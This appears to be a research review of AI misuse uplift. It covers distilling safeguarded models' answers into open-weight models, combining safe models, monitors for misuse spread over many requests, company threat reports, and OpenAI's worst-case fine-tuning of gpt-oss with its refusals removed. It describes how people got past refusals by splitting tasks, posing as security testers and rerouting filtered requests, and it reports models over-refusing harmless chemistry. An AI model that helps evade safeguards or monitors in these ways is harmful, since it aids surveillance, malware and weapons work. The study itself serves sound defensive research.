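The most direct evidence on safeguards comes from comparing two sets of training data from the same frontier model. One was harmless, and the other was harmful data that the researchers could obtain only by bypassing the model's refusals. Training on the harmful set recovered 50.9% of the gap, while training on the harmless set recovered 33.7%. By this measure, refusals cut the gain by about a third.

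That third understates the full value of the safeguards. Without them, nobody would need to train a second model, because they could put the hazardous questions to the frontier model itself, which scores 100% by definition. The harmful training set also left out every substance that appeared in the test, which a real builder would have no reason to do. With the safeguards in place, the person closed only about 39% of the gap to the frontier model and had to do extra work to get there.

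The protection from refusals weakens as frontier models improve, however. Harmless answers from Claude 4 Opus produced a better model (71.1%) than harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet did (50.9%), so about a year of general progress more than made up for the lack of harmful answers.

### From a better answer to a working result

The 39% figure is the share of the gap between Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet that was recovered, not a chance of success, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was itself some way from reliable. On the harmless published procedures, a model that closed 39% of that gap would score about 1.5, which is only 18% of the way from Llama's score to the vetted procedure's.

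An average score also doesn't reflect how much errors matter in chemistry, where one wrong step can ruin a whole procedure. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a procedure has ten steps, all of which must be right, and that each succeeds or fails independently.

| Model | Each step right | All ten right |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 70% | 3% |
| Tuned | 80% | 11% |
| Strong | 95% | 60% |

The tuned model has recovered 40% of the gap in step quality, but only 14% of the gap in finished procedures. In real work, an error doesn't always ruin the procedure, because a trained chemist notices some errors and tries again, though a novice would notice fewer. A modest gain may still matter, since the chance of getting all ten steps right in this example has nearly quadrupled.

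Tests with real laboratory results suggest that written chemistry is easier for language models than predicting how experiments turn out. *onepot-Bench 0* (Wang, Tyrin and Boiko, 2026) tested models on unpublished results from the laboratory of a company that automates chemistry. Frontier models did well on basic questions about molecules. But a simple statistical model trained on the company's data was better than every language model at predicting whether a reaction had worked, for every type of reaction, with one exception. Given two catalysts, one of which had worked, no model picked the right one significantly more often than chance. The reactions were harmless, and several of the models were from 2026, much newer than those in Kaunismaa and colleagues' study.

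*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on written biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found no such gain in the laboratory, where 153 novices worked for eight weeks. Four of the 77 who had the internet and frontier models with the safety filters switched off completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%).

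The trial had too few successes to rule out a moderate benefit. People with AI got further through most of the intermediate steps, and a later analysis estimated that they would succeed at a typical task about 1.4 times as often, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Still, the benefit was clear on written tasks but hard to detect in the lab. Results in biology may not carry over to chemistry, and neither experiment involved a specialised model, but both experiments are reasons to give less weight to a score based entirely on text.

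The models in Kaunismaa and colleagues' study are also old by now. Today's frontier models would presumably make better teachers than Claude 4 Opus, but today's open-weight models also start from a much higher level than Llama 3.3 70B. Some may already exceed the level the study used for comparison without any special training, and it is unknown how much a safeguarded model's harmless answers would add to one of those. In their conference slides, Kaunismaa and colleagues also ask whether the effect would appear in biology, which they think may depend more on stored knowledge.

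### Defences and their cost to chemists

A provider sees only harmless questions and answers in a case like this, so refusing them means refusing ordinary chemistry. In the study, a demonstration system with strict filters refused 99.92% of the researchers' harmless chemistry questions, including very basic ones, which would have made it useless to a chemistry student. The researchers still obtained enough harmless material from it to recover 49.0% of the gap, about the same as the 47.2% they recovered with a comparable model without the filters. More refusals of that kind would make a model much less useful and do little to prevent these gains.

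Current models vary a lot in how often they refuse legitimate chemistry requests. In the version of Wang and colleagues' test used for the headline scores, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 refused about 95% of requests about harmless compounds. Claude Fable 5 was much better at telling harmless compounds from dangerous ones, but still refused between 38 and 75 of 800 elementary questions about molecules' properties, such as their weight, and refused more when it reasoned for longer.

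Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest that providers limit their models' more advanced scientific abilities to vetted customers, which would require an identity check. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind already works somewhat like this, with weaker refusals but restricted access. Established laboratories can probably accept such a system, but students, small companies and independent researchers would have more trouble proving that they qualify. A determined person might also borrow or steal a vetted account, and vetting can't stop anyone from getting the answers from an open-weight model.

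Another proposal is for open-weight developers to test, before release, how much their model would gain from this kind of training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to cover malicious fine-tuning. Such a test doesn't affect legitimate chemists unless the developer then weakens the model or withholds it. But the result goes out of date as new frontier models appear. Llama 3.3 70B recovered 38.8% of the gap when trained on one frontier model's answers and 71.1% when trained on a later model's. Because developers can't recall the weights after release, they would have to leave a margin for future frontier models, and it's hard to say how large it should be.

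The slides mention a third idea, which is to remove dangerous knowledge from open-weight models or replace it with false facts. Removal might make the method less effective if the missing knowledge is narrow enough, though later training could restore some of it. False facts would be a hazard to chemists who came across them while doing legitimate work. Kaunismaa and colleagues present all of these ideas as starting points and say that neither of their two main proposals is perfect.

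### Combining two models at the time of use

Before this study, *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) described how a safe model can contribute to harm through another model. Its experiments gave a frontier model the difficult but harmless part of a job and a weaker, more compliant model the easy but harmful part. In one experiment, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together produced a working program with a deliberate security flaw 43% of the time, while neither succeeded more than about 3% of the time alone.

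Two other open-weight models gained less. Mistral 7B succeeded 24% of the time by itself and 50% with Claude's help, and the other improved only from 25% to 31%. An AI model graded the answers and another wrote the questions, so the exact rates are less reliable than the overall pattern.

A developer testing Claude 3 Opus alone would have seen it refuse and recorded a success rate of zero, while someone testing Llama 2 70B alone would have found that it complied but lacked the ability. Both tests would have been accurate, but neither would have predicted the 43% success rate of the two models together. A model that passed at release could also become more useful for harm when someone else releases a better model to combine with it. Jones and colleagues therefore want developers to test combinations of models, and to keep doing so for as long as a model is in use.

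In their experiments, the frontier model was needed every time, whereas in Kaunismaa and colleagues' version it is needed only until the training data is complete.

### Looking for misuse across many requests

If no single request looks harmful, a provider can try looking at many together. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) tests how well this works when someone spreads a harmful task over many innocent-looking questions. It uses questions that weak models got wrong, that a safeguarded model refused, and that strong models could answer when they didn't refuse. Only about 1% of the 4,800 candidates qualified, leaving 50 multiple-choice questions in biology and some more in cybersecurity.

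GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly when asked directly, far below chance because refusals counted as wrong answers. When the researchers split the task into smaller questions, accuracy rose to 50.6%. The test uses exam questions, so it is weak evidence of whether anyone could carry out a harmful project.

AUC, the measure used to score detectors, is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen harmful item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. A standard filter that checked one request at a time scored 0.60 on the smaller questions. Training it on examples of this kind of misuse raised its score to 0.76, still below the 0.89 it reached on more conventional attempts to get around refusals.

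The researchers then applied detectors to each user's history. The system kept up to 30 of the user's most suspicious requests, and a model evaluated them together. The trained filter improved only slightly, from 0.76 to 0.79. A larger general model improved from 0.71 to 0.86, presumably because it was better at recognising how the requests were related. Even at 0.86, when comparing a harmful user with a harmless one, the detector would rate the harmless user as more suspicious about one time in seven. False alarms also rose when a few harmful requests were mixed with many harmless ones, and the approach assumes that the provider can trace requests to one person.

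Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) addressed that last assumption in a follow-up, *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. They built a monitor that groups similar requests from different accounts and passes the most suspicious groups to a language model for review, then tested it on cybersecurity tasks hidden in simulated traffic. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 81% to 87% of the attacks, compared with 75% for an ordinary monitor at a similar rate of false alarms. When the ratio was a hundred to one, it caught 66% and the ordinary monitor caught 55%.

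At that setting, the monitor wrongly refused something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. At that rate, it would have interrupted about 400 of the roughly 27,200 harmless conversations in the larger simulations. A real service has far more traffic and probably a much smaller share of misuse. The researchers report that the monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large, and they say that the monitor does not solve the problem.

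*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) proposes tracking what each user has obtained instead of scoring how suspicious their requests look. Experts list the components of a harmful project in advance, and the system checks off each one when it appears in the model's output, even if the components appear many sessions apart. It flags the user once a set share of the list has been checked off. Harmless activity in between does not lower the count. The system tracks each account separately, assumes that users do not adapt to it, and can recognise only projects that someone has listed.

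All three systems look for pieces of a harmful task. The chemistry answers in Kaunismaa and colleagues' main experiment were not pieces of one, and a reviewer who read them all together would have found only harmless chemistry. The pattern of collection might stand out, because it involves many similar questions in a short time. Providers look for the same sign when rival companies copy their models on a large scale. But a company building a chemistry tutor could produce the same pattern, and none of the three studies tested whether a detector can tell the two apart.

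## Recorded cases of people using mainstream models to build misuse tools

AI companies publish some of their findings on misuse of their services in threat reports. In several reported cases, someone used a safeguarded model to write software for spying, fraud or hacking. The models include older and cheaper ones as well as the most capable, so "mainstream" describes them better than "frontier".

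A person can use a mainstream model to write or repair a misuse tool, which then works without the model. The tool can also send requests to the model while it runs, in which case the model's developer receives them and can block them. If the model was used only to write or repair the tool, banning the user doesn't stop a tool that is already running elsewhere.

### The "Peer Review" surveillance tool

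OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) describes the best-known case of users building a misuse tool. OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. Their operators wrote in Chinese, worked during office hours in mainland China and seemed to type their requests by hand. OpenAI called the operation "Peer Review" because the accounts were promoting and reviewing surveillance tools.

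The operators used ChatGPT for much of their office work. They had it look up politicians and think tanks, translate screenshots, some of which showed announcements of Uyghur rights protests, and write comments about Chinese dissident groups. One of their main activities was producing sales descriptions for a monitoring tool, the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". According to these descriptions, the tool collected posts from X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms, picked out calls to attend human rights demonstrations, and passed the findings to the Chinese authorities. The operators also had ChatGPT proofread claims that findings had already reached Chinese embassies and intelligence agents who were watching protests in the United States, Germany and Britain.

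A separate account in the group used ChatGPT to debug and modify code that seemed intended to run the tool. The model that appeared most often in this code was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. The tool was to run it through Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. The same account mentioned Alibaba's Qwen and an unspecified DeepSeek model, but OpenAI links those mentions to other code, apparently for analysing malware. Axios quoted Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, as saying only that the actor "at least mentions" using several models.

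OpenAI saw no evidence of the tool running on its own models, and it could not tell whether, how or where anyone had used the code. The evidence that ChatGPT helped with the code is strong, but the evidence that the finished tool ran on Llama is weaker because it shows only what the programmer planned. The claim that Chinese security services received live reports rests on sales descriptions that OpenAI could not verify, and their writers had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

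OpenAI wrote that measuring the impact would require information from others, including the operators of any open-source models involved. A person who runs a copy of Llama on a private computer is its only operator.

Nothing in the case suggests that anyone had fine-tuned Llama or removed its refusals. The tool was built to sort and summarise social media posts, which an ordinary model will do for a newspaper or a marketing department. The harm came from who would receive the summaries. Someone building a similar tool may not need an unrestricted model.

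### Builder cases since then

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), a report on operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a much larger surveillance system. One Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, built a platform called Lakana 360 for Mali's state intelligence service. It monitors call records, text messages and voice calls for about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. A language model inside the platform writes a dossier on any phone number an officer enters. The subscriber had the warrant requirement removed from that component.

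Anthropic describes Claude as the project's main engineering workforce. It acknowledges that banning the account stopped further design work but left the finished platform running, because the platform uses local models on the customer's own premises. Anthropic doesn't say which local models the platform uses or how the company discovered the account.

Another user, whom Anthropic takes to be a defence researcher in China, had Claude write about 16 modules of software for planning how to jam radars and suppress air defences. Partway through, he changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. He too connected his software to a second model on his own network, so at least part of it could presumably keep working after Anthropic banned his accounts. Anthropic found him through its investigations into weapons work, helped by content that its safeguards had flagged.

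In Iran, two units that Anthropic links to paramilitary and domestic security agencies used 16 Claude accounts. One of the units built a browser extension that posed as a prayer-times utility and collected the identities of social media users. Claude refused the units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but Anthropic admits that its safeguards let through many requests for help building the surveillance software. The finished extension was ordinary software with no sign of an AI model inside, so running it required no further requests that a model could refuse.

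In a second Iranian case, a user was building spyware and fake login pages aimed at people inside Iran. Claude refused about nine in ten of the openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work into small web-development jobs. Anthropic saw the user build and test the software but saw no live operations.

A model can also refuse only part of a request. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a user who asked ChatGPT to propose a system for watching "key persons" on social media. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but none on collecting it. That seems a sensible place to draw the line, though any database engineer could have given the same advice.

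Cases involving hacking tools are more common, and most of those tools contain no AI model. OpenAI (2025) banned a Russian-speaking group that used ChatGPT to develop and debug Windows malware hidden in an add-on for video games. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes how APT27, a Chinese hacking group, used Google's Gemini model to speed up work on an application for managing a fleet of devices. Google thinks the devices were relays to hide where attacks came from. A company that manages delivery drivers' phones might ask for much the same software, so Google had to infer the purpose from details such as the number of relays each connection passed through.

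### When the model runs inside the tool

The main contrast is the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which a suspected state-sponsored group used Claude Code. According to Anthropic's account, quoted on the security blog mbgsec (2025), a human operator entered a target, and the group's agent framework then set Claude to scout several organisations at once, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The operators got past Claude's refusals by pretending to work for security firms that were testing defences. Because Claude was carrying out the attack itself, the activity passed through Anthropic's service as it happened, and its sustained volume eventually triggered detection.

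The developer of the model behind a misuse tool can still miss the harm if it looks at one request at a time. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, February 2026) describes HONESTCUE, malware that sends Gemini a fixed request for code and then runs the answer. Google concedes that the request would probably not look malicious to anyone who didn't know where it came from. Blocking a tool's access to the model may also work only temporarily. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the operators of PROMPTSPY, Android malware that uses Gemini to navigate a victim's phone, could remotely replace the key that gives the malware access to Gemini.

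Some operations use the same model to build a tool and to run it. A Chinese app studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play the people users met on them. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic counted over 4,700 invented personas in conversation with at least 25,000 real people. Other companies' models suggested replies for the studio's human workers and edited profile pictures. Claude's instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play app, and the fraud was not visible in any single conversation.

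The Russian espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 used Claude to write malware and to run parts of its break-ins. When a security product detected the malware, the group's AI agents rewrote it until it went undetected. A ban probably hinders a group like this more than it hindered the consultant in Mali, because the group still needs a model to keep rewriting its malware, though it could switch to another one.

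The case closest to the two-model problem involves a platform for life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Anthropic found the platform in May 2026, after a biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application about altering a virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. The platform's developer later changed the software to send biology requests to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, which the developer had presented as a fix for excessive refusals.

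The developer's explanation was also plausible, because a business that serves scientists has a legitimate reason to want a second model when the first refuses too much. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm. It banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

| Case | Role of the mainstream model | What the finished tool runs on |
|---|---|---|
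| "Peer Review" monitoring tool | Builder | Probably Llama 3.1 8B |
| Lakana 360, Mali | Builder | Unnamed local models |
| Radar-jamming planner, China | Builder | Its own code, linked to a self-hosted model |
| Browser extension, Iran | Builder | Ordinary software |
| Espionage campaign, November 2025 | Engine | Claude |
| PROMPTSPY | Engine | Gemini |
| Dating apps | Both | Claude and other companies' models |
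| Platform for life scientists | Both | Claude, with biology requests sent to other models |

### Helping to train a model for abuse

In all of these cases, the mainstream model helped with software. No public case clearly shows a mainstream model helping to train an unrestricted model for abuse.

Of the recorded cases, a drone project in Russia comes closest to using a safeguarded model to build a specialised one without safeguards. A small team, probably freelancers, used Claude Code to write and test software for a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets, including people, without a human decision. Anthropic lists a small onboard language model, meant to decide whether a drone should attack, observe or return, among the parts the team built with Claude. The team also trained an image classifier on footage of fighting in Ukraine to separate "enemy" from "friendly". The project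 got as far as simulations and code on real circuit boards before Anthropic banned the accounts.

Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude wrote the training code or prepared the footage, and "building" the language model could just mean fitting an existing one into the software. But Claude Code was writing and testing the team's programs, so it would be a little surprising if it had no part in the training. The image classifier would have had no safeguards to remove, because a model that only labels pictures has no refusals.

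In a less clear case, a surveillance vendor had Claude sort social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location and politics, and write posts for invented people. Anthropic mentions a "synthetic training corpus" and a classifier in its notes on the case, so the vendor may have been using some of this material to train its own sorting model. Anthropic doesn't say so, and it thinks the posts were meant for fake accounts.

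Anthropic's accounts of Chinese AI companies that copied Claude without permission give much clearer evidence of help with training. SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software, then launch and monitor the training runs. Safeguards did hinder Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, when its training data were about hacking. Zhipu collected another American model's solutions to hacking exercises and had Claude Opus 4.6 grade them. It had first tried Claude Fable, but Fable's cyber safeguards made the answers less useful, so it moved to models that its staff thought were less protected.

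These companies were developing commercial models, and Anthropic reports no plan to use the models for crime. Anthropic competes with these companies, which is a reason for some caution about its account of their conduct. Claude's safeguards don't carry over to a copy, as Anthropic warns, but a company can train its own refusals into the copy. Anthropic doesn't report whether these companies did.

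The lack of a clear case is only weak evidence that nobody is doing this. Agents became reasonably good at training models only recently, and Anthropic's cases end in August. It is also easier to download an unrestricted model or buy access to one than to train one.

### What threat reports leave out

Threat reports cover only the people companies caught, many of whom were careless. The people behind the "Peer Review" accounts used ChatGPT both to debug their tool's code and to write sales pitches for it. One of them also had ChatGPT write what looked like a performance review, which claimed that its author had written phishing emails for clients. A programmer who had asked only for debugging would have been much harder to distinguish from other customers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places a meaningful share of threat activity in a "gray zone" of requests that could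 be innocent or abusive, such as modifying code or creating a website. OpenAI therefore looks at patterns of behaviour, which has the same weaknesses as any detection across many requests.

A company sometimes learns that a user has turned to other models only because the user was careless. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. From reports like this one, OpenAI learned that the campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT, and that the wider programme ran Chinese open-weight models on its own machines. If the user had polished the reports elsewhere, OpenAI would have recorded only the refusal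 and probably counted it as a success.

The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. Broader counts include only the misuse that companies detect. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reports in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that, in an analysis of 832 accounts Anthropic had banned, 67.3%, or about 560, had used AI to write malware. Malware was therefore the most common use among the people Anthropic caught, but it is also easier to recognise than a data-cleaning script, and nobody knows how many people building either went unnoticed. Mishcon de Reya adds that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid being watched.

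Investigators usually see either a tool being built or the finished tool. OpenAI had the conversations about the "Peer Review" tool but never saw it running. Google Threat Intelligence Group had a criminal group's finished program for getting past a login check but hadn't seen it being built. It was highly confident that an AI model had helped, because the code had textbook formatting, many explanatory notes and an invented severity score. Google didn't think the model was Gemini, but it couldn't tell which model it was or whether it had safeguards.

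Even a complete record would not show how much uplift the models provided. Anthropic's September report defines uplift as how much more harm people caused with AI than without it, which compares using AI with using no AI at all. But the consultant in Mali could have tried an open-weight coding model instead, and whoever installed the platform's local models would have known how to set one up. If Claude had refused, the work might have taken a few weeks longer, or he might never have finished it. Anthropic's account shows that Claude did most of the engineering, but it doesn't show which of these would have happened.

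## OpenAI's worst-case test of its own open-weight model

The operators in the "Peer Review" case planned their surveillance tool around a small Llama model, apparently without altering it. A more ambitious builder could train an open-weight model further, so the risk of releasing one depends partly on what other people could turn it into. OpenAI tried to measure that risk before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers trained copies of the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology or in cybersecurity, as an attacker might. They did not release these copies.

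Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often a model refused unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that these figures describe only the model as released, and a determined attacker would modify it before using it. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, gpt-oss scored zero as released because it refused to answer. After further training by OpenAI, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%.

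### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

The training had two parts. One cut the model's refusal rate to nearly 0% without harming its performance on general science questions. The other built up its skill in a single domain and had it practise with tools, including a web browser for biology and a command line for cybersecurity.

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew how to train models, had good training software, could gather specialist data and had a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars. This attacker couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train gpt-oss a good deal further. OpenAI used its own most effective training methods to find an upper limit on how dangerous the model could become, since few other people could make it dangerous if OpenAI's engineers couldn't.

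The threshold was the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they already have, in creating known biological threats. The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High in both domains. For biology, the researchers used a version of o3 that didn't refuse, to represent the most that someone could get out of the closed model by evading its refusals or splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking questions. They also tested three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to see how much gpt-oss would add to what anyone could already download.

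OpenAI's framework also tracks whether a model could speed up AI research, the category closest to tool-building help. Wallace and colleagues left it out because gpt-oss was not close to High in this category and a little extra training was unlikely to change that. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) therefore gives research scores only for the unaltered models. On a test of reproducing OpenAI staff's code changes, those models came within two points of o4-mini, one of the company's closed models.

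### Below o3 and close to other open models

| Biology test | Expert baseline | Altered gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about creating threats | About 20% | Above | Below | Level with all three |
| Multiple choice on hands-on knowledge | 80% | Below | 1 point above | Level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published lab procedures | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
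| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |

The altered model answered written questions well but was still worse than experts at working out why a laboratory procedure had failed. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the altered model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

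OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during the test, and OpenAI found that they were already competitive with its altered model. Their release reduced how much gpt-oss would add to what open-weight models could already do. The true addition was probably smaller still, because OpenAI gave the extra training only to its own model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this underestimates the worst case for the other three.

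In cybersecurity, the training hardly helped. The altered model's gain on professional-level hacking puzzles was within the margin of error, and its score was 3 points below o3's. None of the models completed any of the five exercises on simulated networks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals made no difference, and browsing produced useful information only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as misjudging time limits, mishandling tools and abandoning promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts in private, but that many on someone else's live system would probably attract attention.

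OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model had not reached High in either domain. Wallace and colleagues found that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to what open-weight models could do in biology but would not significantly advance it. OpenAI released gpt-oss partly because of these results. The abstract of the later conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes the "net new harm" from the release as limited.

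### What the outside reviewers asked for

OpenAI had asked SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, to review its methods. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers marked as urgent.

One of the three urgent recommendations OpenAI declined was to calculate a combined score for closed and open models, using the closed model's answer wherever it didn't refuse. OpenAI replied that this score would reveal little because its closed models already answered nearly all the test questions, most of which were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. That is a fair point about those questions, but it also means that the tests could not have shown what two models might achieve together on a task that one of them refuses.

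METR (2025) objected mainly to the threshold for a High rating. The older o3 had beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all except the one on errors in published procedures. The rating therefore seemed to depend heavily on that one test, and OpenAI had not published its criteria. OpenAI told METR that it decides by a "holistic process". It later added that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them.

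Whether the models appear better or worse than experts also depends on the choice of expert baseline. On the multiple-choice test, every model scored below 80%, the experts' score when the researchers counted their most common answer to each question. But every model also beat 63%, the score of an expert who did better than four fifths of the group.

METR's review was limited. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. Recommendations had to be achievable within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model. METR removed a reference to an earlier draft of the paper at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions did not change.

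### From a skilled team to everyone else

If the ceiling was accurate, OpenAI's result was reassuring about less skilled builders as well. A beginner with a coding agent was unlikely to do better than OpenAI's engineers had done with the same model. For a model that does reach a dangerous level after training, the number of people who can do the training matters much more. A rough calculation shows why:

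expected successes = people who try × share who can build the model × chance of success with it

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people try, 1% of them can train the model they need, and 2% of those then carry out the harmful act. The expected number of successes is 0.2. If coding agents raise the share who can train the model from 1% to 30%, the expected number rises to 6. A worst-case test gives information about the 2%, which is the same in both cases, but not about the share who can train the model.

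PostTrainBench suggests that this share is growing, at least for small models and harmless tasks. OpenAI's results suggest that modifying gpt-oss didn't take much expertise in the first place. Most of the biology improvement came from removing refusals and adding the browser; the specialist data contributed less. Removing refusals is already common, so a less skilled person could probably have achieved most of OpenAI's biology improvement for far less than a seven-figure sum.

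One skilled builder can also supply many users by publishing the altered weights. METR notes that OpenAI's assumptions excluded a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and then releases the new weights. The start-up might have no harmful aim, and people who used its model would not need its budget or expertise.

The ceiling measured in August 2025 also depended on the help available then, so it may have risen since, even though the weights haven't changed. OpenAI's test included a little tool-building help, because o3 wrote some of the biology training data. The researchers also trained gpt-oss on successful solutions to hacking puzzles from an internal model related to o3, but this brought no improvement. Training on a newer model's output might work better, as it did in Kaunismaa and colleagues' chemistry experiments. Better agent frameworks can also partly correct the weaknesses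 that held gpt-oss back in cybersecurity, such as poor use of time and tools.

Someone with a harmful aim would now probably start from a stronger open-weight model than gpt-oss, so each new release needs its own test. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach High capability if progress continued at a similar pace.

### The ability behind the refusals

OpenAI's test estimated what experts could add to a model. The research organisation FAR.AI has measured something much easier to achieve, which is the ability that becomes available once someone removes a model's refusals. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, multiply two figures:

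effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology that the model answers correctly. Compliance is how readily it goes along with dangerous requests. The safety gap is the product of accuracy and compliance after someone removes the safeguards, minus the same product before. The figures below are invented and use the same compliance percentages for both models.

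| Model | Accuracy | Compliance before | Compliance after | Product before | Product after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 40% | 10% | 90% | 4% | 36% | 32 points |
| Larger | 80% | 10% | 90% | 8% | 72% | 64 points |

Dombrowski and colleagues tested Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights and found that the gap grew with size. As the example shows, the gap can grow because larger models know more, even if they refuse just as reliably as smaller ones and lose their refusals just as easily. A wide gap therefore doesn't show that the developer taught refusals poorly. Better refusals would widen it slightly by lowering the score before removal, unless they were also harder to remove.

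The measure is rough because accuracy and compliance come from different sets of questions, and a model that guesses on a multiple-choice test will get some answers right. Dombrowski and colleagues also used small datasets and only two ways of removing safeguards, so other methods might reveal more. Unlike OpenAI, they did not try to teach the models anything new. But their result is relevant to more people than OpenAI's, because removing refusals takes much less money and skill than months of specialist training.

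### Describing the attacker before the test

The two measurements rest on very different assumptions about who is altering the model, and many evaluations leave such assumptions unstated. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes that developers describe the attacker in advance using six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the domain, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time. Each attribute has several levels, based on research into terrorism, biosecurity and cybersecurity. The proposal began as a master's project at Tsinghua University and was made public in August 2026.

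Zhang compares this to medical trials, in which researchers often publish their analysis plan before collecting data. A developer who fixes the attacker's budget and skills beforehand can't later choose the assumptions that make a model look safe. Results from different companies would also be easier to compare. Zhang considers this practice most urgent for open-weight models, which developers can't withdraw after release.

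OpenAI described its attacker in more detail than many developers do. The person training the model was an expert with a large budget, but the High threshold in biology concerns help to novices. The builder and the user must usually be different people, and the risk depends on how the model gets from one to the other. Separate profiles for each would make that step explicit.

AI agents make the builder's profile harder to define. Zhang treats technical sophistication as an attribute of the attacker, but someone who can't program may now be able to train a small model by instructing an agent. A profile written before a release could be out of date a few months later, even if the person's own skills, money and time hadn't changed.

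Clearer assumptions make a test easier to interpret, but they don't make it more likely to reveal a danger. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told a Canadian parliamentary hearing in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. OpenAI's failure to raise its model's hacking score is evidence that doing so was hard, but a team with different data or better software might have managed it.

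### Kimi and the tests of 2026

Tests like OpenAI's do not seem to have become routine. Casper and colleagues say there has been limited research on safety tools made specifically for open-weight models. Two tests of Kimi models from the Chinese developer Moonshot are informative about cyber risk, but neither measured how much more dangerous the released model could become with further training.

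NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, published in July 2026, describes a test by the UK government's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The test measured how far models could get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. NIST reports that Kimi K3 scored 32%, better than GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity the month before. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that K3 was far behind the leading American models, but that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks, so nobody needed to remove its refusals to use it for this work.

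Moonshot ran the other test on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3. It announced the model in October and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. During training, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in a later stage of training. Moonshot removed both from the version it released and kept the general programming tasks.

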